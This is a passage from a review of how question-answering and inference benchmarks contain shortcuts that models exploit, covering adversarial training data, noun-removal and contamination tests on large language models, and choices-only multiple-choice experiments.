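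The comparison with BERT as the opponent used three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with equal numbers of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second a random sample of questions by the same writers, and the third questions written without a model. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on each.

| Training questions | Test questions that fooled BERT | Test questions written without a model |
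|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 |
| Random sample by the same writers | 69.8 | 87.8 |
| Written without a model | 65.3 | 88.9 |

Keeping only the questions that fooled the model raised scores on the difficult questions by 5.9 points. The random sample raised them by 4.5 points, with about a quarter of the loss on the standard questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from how people write when they are trying to fool a model, and selecting only the successful questions added little.

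Training on adversarial questions also usually helped on AdversarialQA, where RoBERTa's exact match score was 6 to 9 points higher after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the standard ones. But models trained on adversarial questions usually did worse on a collection of 12 other datasets.

Kaushik and colleagues' results may look less favourable than Bartolo and colleagues' because their question writers had to fool stronger models. Bartolo and colleagues' RoBERTa gained 4.1 points on Natural Questions after training on questions written to fool the weaker BiDAF, but lost 1.2 after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa. Kaushik and colleagues used only strong models, which may push writers towards questions that people seldom ask. For instance, they noticed that more of the adversarial questions required reasoning with numbers.

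Mikula and colleagues measured the reliance on shortcuts directly and found that RoBERTa-large's word-distance gap was 1.7 points after training on AdversarialQA, compared with 4.8 after SQuAD. This reduction was much larger than any of the three training methods achieved with BERT-base, even though nobody had designed AdversarialQA to counter this cue. Advising question writers to avoid the paragraph's words may have helped by leaving fewer words to match.

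Even here, RoBERTa didn't get better at finding distant answers. Its exact match on them fell from 82.4% to 80.1%, and the gap narrowed because accuracy on nearby answers fell further. Some of that loss probably comes from testing on SQuAD after training on another dataset. Bartolo and colleagues avoided the loss in overall score with mixed training, but they didn't measure whether it also keeps the word-distance gap small.

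## Do large language models without task-specific fine-tuning behave the same way?

The remedies in the previous section all change fine-tuning, a step that users of large language models usually skip. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, learn to continue text by training on enormous collections that include much of the public web, and most are also trained to follow instructions. A user puts the passage and question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Because the model is not fine-tuned on SQuAD, it has less opportunity to learn the habits of SQuAD's crowdworkers.

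Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much fine-tuning helps a model that is given the answer options but not the question. They used MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. With only a prompt, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, chose correctly 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning it on the options of other questions raised this to 41%. The options therefore contain cues that a model can use to beat guessing without training examples, though it needs examples to use them fully.

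A model's web training text may also include the benchmark and its answers, which researchers call contamination. If the model still scores well when words are removed, it may be following a cue, or it may have memorized the question or learned the fact from other text.

### Eight large models with the nouns removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to tell these explanations apart. Most of their tests use natural language inference, the task in MNLI and SNLI of judging whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or undetermined. They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset that should contain fewer cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. In one test they removed every noun from the premise and the hypothesis. People in earlier experiments of this type found many of the altered items difficult or impossible to label.

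The table gives each model's accuracy on the original text, and R, the share of above-chance performance that remains without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds of data collection. Only RoBERTa was fine-tuned for the task, and only Grok 4.7 reasons before answering.

| | MNLI, original | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, original | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
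| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly keep 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Fine-tuned RoBERTa shows the same contrast as the large models. Size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, keep 68% and 70% on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the gap comes from the datasets, not the models.

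The datasets differ in more than their cues. When the researchers removed numbers instead of nouns, the four open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) kept 96–98% on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI. ANLI's questions evidently depend more on specific details, so removing words should lower scores more on ANLI even if neither dataset had any cues.

Six of the large models kept about 28% of their above-chance performance on both MNLI and ANLI when given only the hypothesis, without the premise. If ANLI's hypotheses contained far fewer clues to the answer than MNLI's, the ANLI figure should be lower. Many ANLI hypotheses are about subjects from Wikipedia, so the models may have already learned whether they are true.

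### Correcting for a preferred answer

Damaged text can push a model towards one answer. When nouns were removed from the text, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI items, up from 63% on the original text. Its accuracy fell partly because of this preference, even where its scores still contained information about the right answer.

To correct for the preference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate each answer's average score over all the items with the same damage and subtract it before picking the highest. In symbols, the corrected answer to item i is

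ŷᵢ = argmaxₐ [sᵢ(a) − (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ(a)]

where sᵢ(a) is the model's score for answer a on item i, and N is the number of items. Suppose a model's scores average 0.70 for "undetermined" and 0.15 each for "true" and "false". On one item it gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The uncorrected answer is "undetermined", but the score for "true" is 0.15 above its average while the other two are below theirs, so the corrected answer is "true". The method doesn't use the right answers.

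The correction makes a large difference for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% on MNLI without it and 49% with it. Mistral Large 3 has the lowest MNLI figure among the direct-answer systems, at 36%, but this figure is uncorrected because the model provides no answer scores, and it is probably too low.

### Did the models remember the questions?

MNLI is an old and widely copied dataset, so models may have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in three ways.

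In the first test, Qwen3.8-27B had to supply a word hidden from an item. It often succeeded by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 29% of the words on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the three rounds of ANLI, so MNLI was no more familiar to it than ANLI. A second test measured the probabilities that the models assigned to the least likely words in each item, since unusually high probabilities can be a sign of memorised text. The larger OLMo model assigned the highest probabilities to such words in the first two rounds of ANLI.

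The OLMo developers publish their training data, which allowed the most direct check. The researchers searched an earlier version of the data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MNLI's, presumably because the ANLI premises come from Wikipedia. They found only 1–4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset. If familiar text made a model robust, the loss of nouns should have hurt performance less on ANLI than on MNLI.

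Within each dataset, the researchers compared items whose premises their search had found against the other items. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage, 7 gave a difference whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and these differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. But finding a premise doesn't mean the model saw the question and its answer, and too few items had a matching hypothesis to test that case. The search also misses reworded copies.

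The evidence for cues on MNLI itself is mixed. A simple classifier that uses only word counts from the hypothesis gets 54.3% of items right, compared with 33% for guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called the items it gets right "easy" and compared how much accuracy the large models lost on easy and hard items when words were removed. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, but it lost more on easy items when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not". Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo show the same reversal, which fits a reliance on such words. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were removed, and the other hosted models, which run on their providers' servers, showed no reliable difference in that test.

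### New items in MNLI's style

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then built 368 items that none of the models could have seen. Most premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the experiment wrote hypotheses for them, following either MNLI's instructions and examples or rules against its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the labels matched the intended answer. That left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid its best-known cues. The other 52 paired sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

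With the nouns removed, all eight large models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (61% on average) than on the cue-free ones (48%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (69% on average) than on the MNLI-style ones (50%). Memorization of these items can't explain either result.

The agreement between the eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same few items. For a single model, the difference between the two styles has a standard error of about eight points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's difference was only four points. The reversal makes the result more convincing, because if one style were simply easier, models should do better on it both times. Length could still explain part of the result, since the cue-free hypotheses are longer and more may be left of them when only nouns and verbs remain.

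Because the test items are new, a large model can't have recalled their answers. But MNLI's training pairs are also public, and if they were in the web text used for pre-training, the model could have learned the dataset's cues from them without fine-tuning.

On undamaged text, the models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right. They can therefore judge these simple inferences without the known cues, even though cues help them when the text is damaged.

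### Answers from background knowledge

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested question answering, using 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that pairs each question with passages of evidence. They removed or damaged the passages but left the questions intact. Models tend to answer "yes" when the evidence is poor, so the researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

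Five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC when given no evidence, and 26–51% on MNLI when given no premise. The questions themselves seem to contain few cues, since a classifier that counted their words did no better on the test questions than always giving the more common answer.

Biomedical knowledge most likely explains how the models performed without evidence. Many of the newer questions appeared after some of the models' training data were collected. When evidence was removed, models kept about as much of their performance on newer questions asking for a name or other short fact as on older ones. There were too few recent yes/no questions to make the same comparison.

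Such knowledge can also make damaged passages look more useful than they are. When the evidence was reduced to its nouns and verbs, the models kept 83–96% of their above-chance AUC. But for most of the models, the damaged passages gave only 51–73% of the improvement over the question alone that the intact passages gave.

### Edited passages

To test whether large models are vulnerable to distractor sentences and other known shortcuts, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit passages from SQuAD and NewsQA. GPT-4 added a distractor at the start or end of the passage, put extra words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and reworded the text near the answer so that it shared fewer words with the question. At most steps it produced several versions, and the researchers kept the one that misled GPT-3.5 most. They then checked by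 hand that the right answer hadn't changed, which left 490 examples in a dataset called ShortcutQA.

| F1 | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-3.5's scores fell the most, as one would expect given that the edits were chosen based on its mistakes. But GPT-4's score on SQuAD also fell by 17.6 points, even though GPT-4 had written the edits itself.

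To find out how much of this loss came from shortcuts, Levy and colleagues ran a control in which GPT-4 extended the passage without regard to the question and rephrased the sentence containing the answer. F1 on these passages was 79.2, so ordinary editing accounts for 8.2 of the 17.6 points. The remaining 9.4 points are an upper estimate of what knowledge of shortcuts added, because they also include the effect of picking the most misleading versions.

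Passages edited by people test models under conditions closer to normal use. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same Wikipedia paragraphs. Fine-tuned encoders lost at most about 3% of their F1, so the researchers collected the questions that the encoders failed and tested large models on them. On 234 such questions from SQuAD 1.1, the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained a reference answer fell from 93.2% with the original passages to 85.9% with the edited ones.

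That fall may have little to do with how well GPT-4o reads. When people checked a sample of the encoders' failures on SQuAD 2.0, they could still find the right answer in only 86% of the revised passages. If the same rate applies here, about 33 of the 234 questions are faulty, which is more than GPT-4o's net loss of 17.

Smaller open-weight models lost an average of 22% on DROP, a dataset whose questions require counting and arithmetic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could affect their results. It would have the opposite effect here from the one in the noun experiment, because a model that remembers the original passage loses its advantage when the text changes.

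### Models that reason before answering

Recent models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Grok 4.7 was the only such model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, and it didn't show the usual contrast between datasets. With nouns removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. The gap was narrower mainly because it did better on ANLI, where its figure is the highest in the table.

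This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general. Grok was tested on only 400 items per task, which gives its MNLI figure a standard error of about seven points, and its scores are not corrected for answer bias. Grok also showed the usual pattern on the new items, keeping 50% on those in MNLI's style and 42% on those without the cues.

Distractors can still mislead reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as the distracting text becomes more similar to the question, these models become less accurate and write longer chains of reasoning. Making the distractors longer doesn't lengthen the reasoning. The paper concludes that the models mistake similar text for useful information, which is also how AddSent's distractors misled earlier systems.

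### Choosing an option without seeing the question

Large language models can do surprisingly well on multiple-choice tests when they see only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models this way on three datasets. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The researchers found no evidence that memorization alone explained the results. Sometimes a model could work out the missing question from the options.

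Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models still rely on the options when they also have the question. Twelve large models showed no such reliance on 820 questions selected to expose it, which agrees with Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion about RoBERTa.

A low score from a prompted model doesn't show that the answer options are free of cues. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose how a scene continues. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag filtered partly to stop models from succeeding without the context, and prompted models did score lower on this version. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the options alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

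In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones from twelve models on ARC and on MMLU and SuperGPQA, which test college and graduate knowledge. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset when the models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the answer options. On ARC's options alone, where guessing gives about 25%, reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 46.4% to 52.9%, and the larger GPT-5 reached 55.7%.

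The difference between answering directly and reasoning first is clearest on SuperGPQA. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their full scores could have come largely from the answer options. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so, at least for these models, it made the score depend more on the question.

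Models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they choose answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given four options, a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, without the question, which asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). It picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer.

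In other cases, the model tried to guess the question and then answered its own guess. When it did this on ARC, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures. Balepur and colleagues consider this strategy less of a problem than picking the odd one out, because it draws on the knowledge the test is meant to measure. They treat the written reasoning as only tentative evidence, since a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

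In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to audit twelve benchmarks. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if it met two conditions: three strong models, by vote, chose the right option without seeing the question, and the question guessed from the options didn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the models got 83% right from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having a shortcut.

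The lower figure assumes that every good guess was inferred rather than remembered. But the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that produces the right question may be remembering it. Even so, removing either the items with shortcuts or the contaminated items did not change the ranking of ten large models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used the same kind of guessing to test whether models had memorised medical exam questions. They showed models the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model did so for about a quarter of the questions. But each model correctly answered 56–71% of all questions without being able to reconstruct them. Memory probably isn't the main source of these scores, although a model might recognise a full question that it couldn't reconstruct from its options.

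When they removed the options instead, the average accuracy of twelve current models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Guessing explains only about 6 points of this drop, since a model that could answer 76% of the questions and guessed the rest from four options would score about 82.3%. The remaining gap of about 25 points doesn't have to come from shortcuts, because the options also show how specific the answer should be and help a reader with partial knowledge rule out wrong answers.
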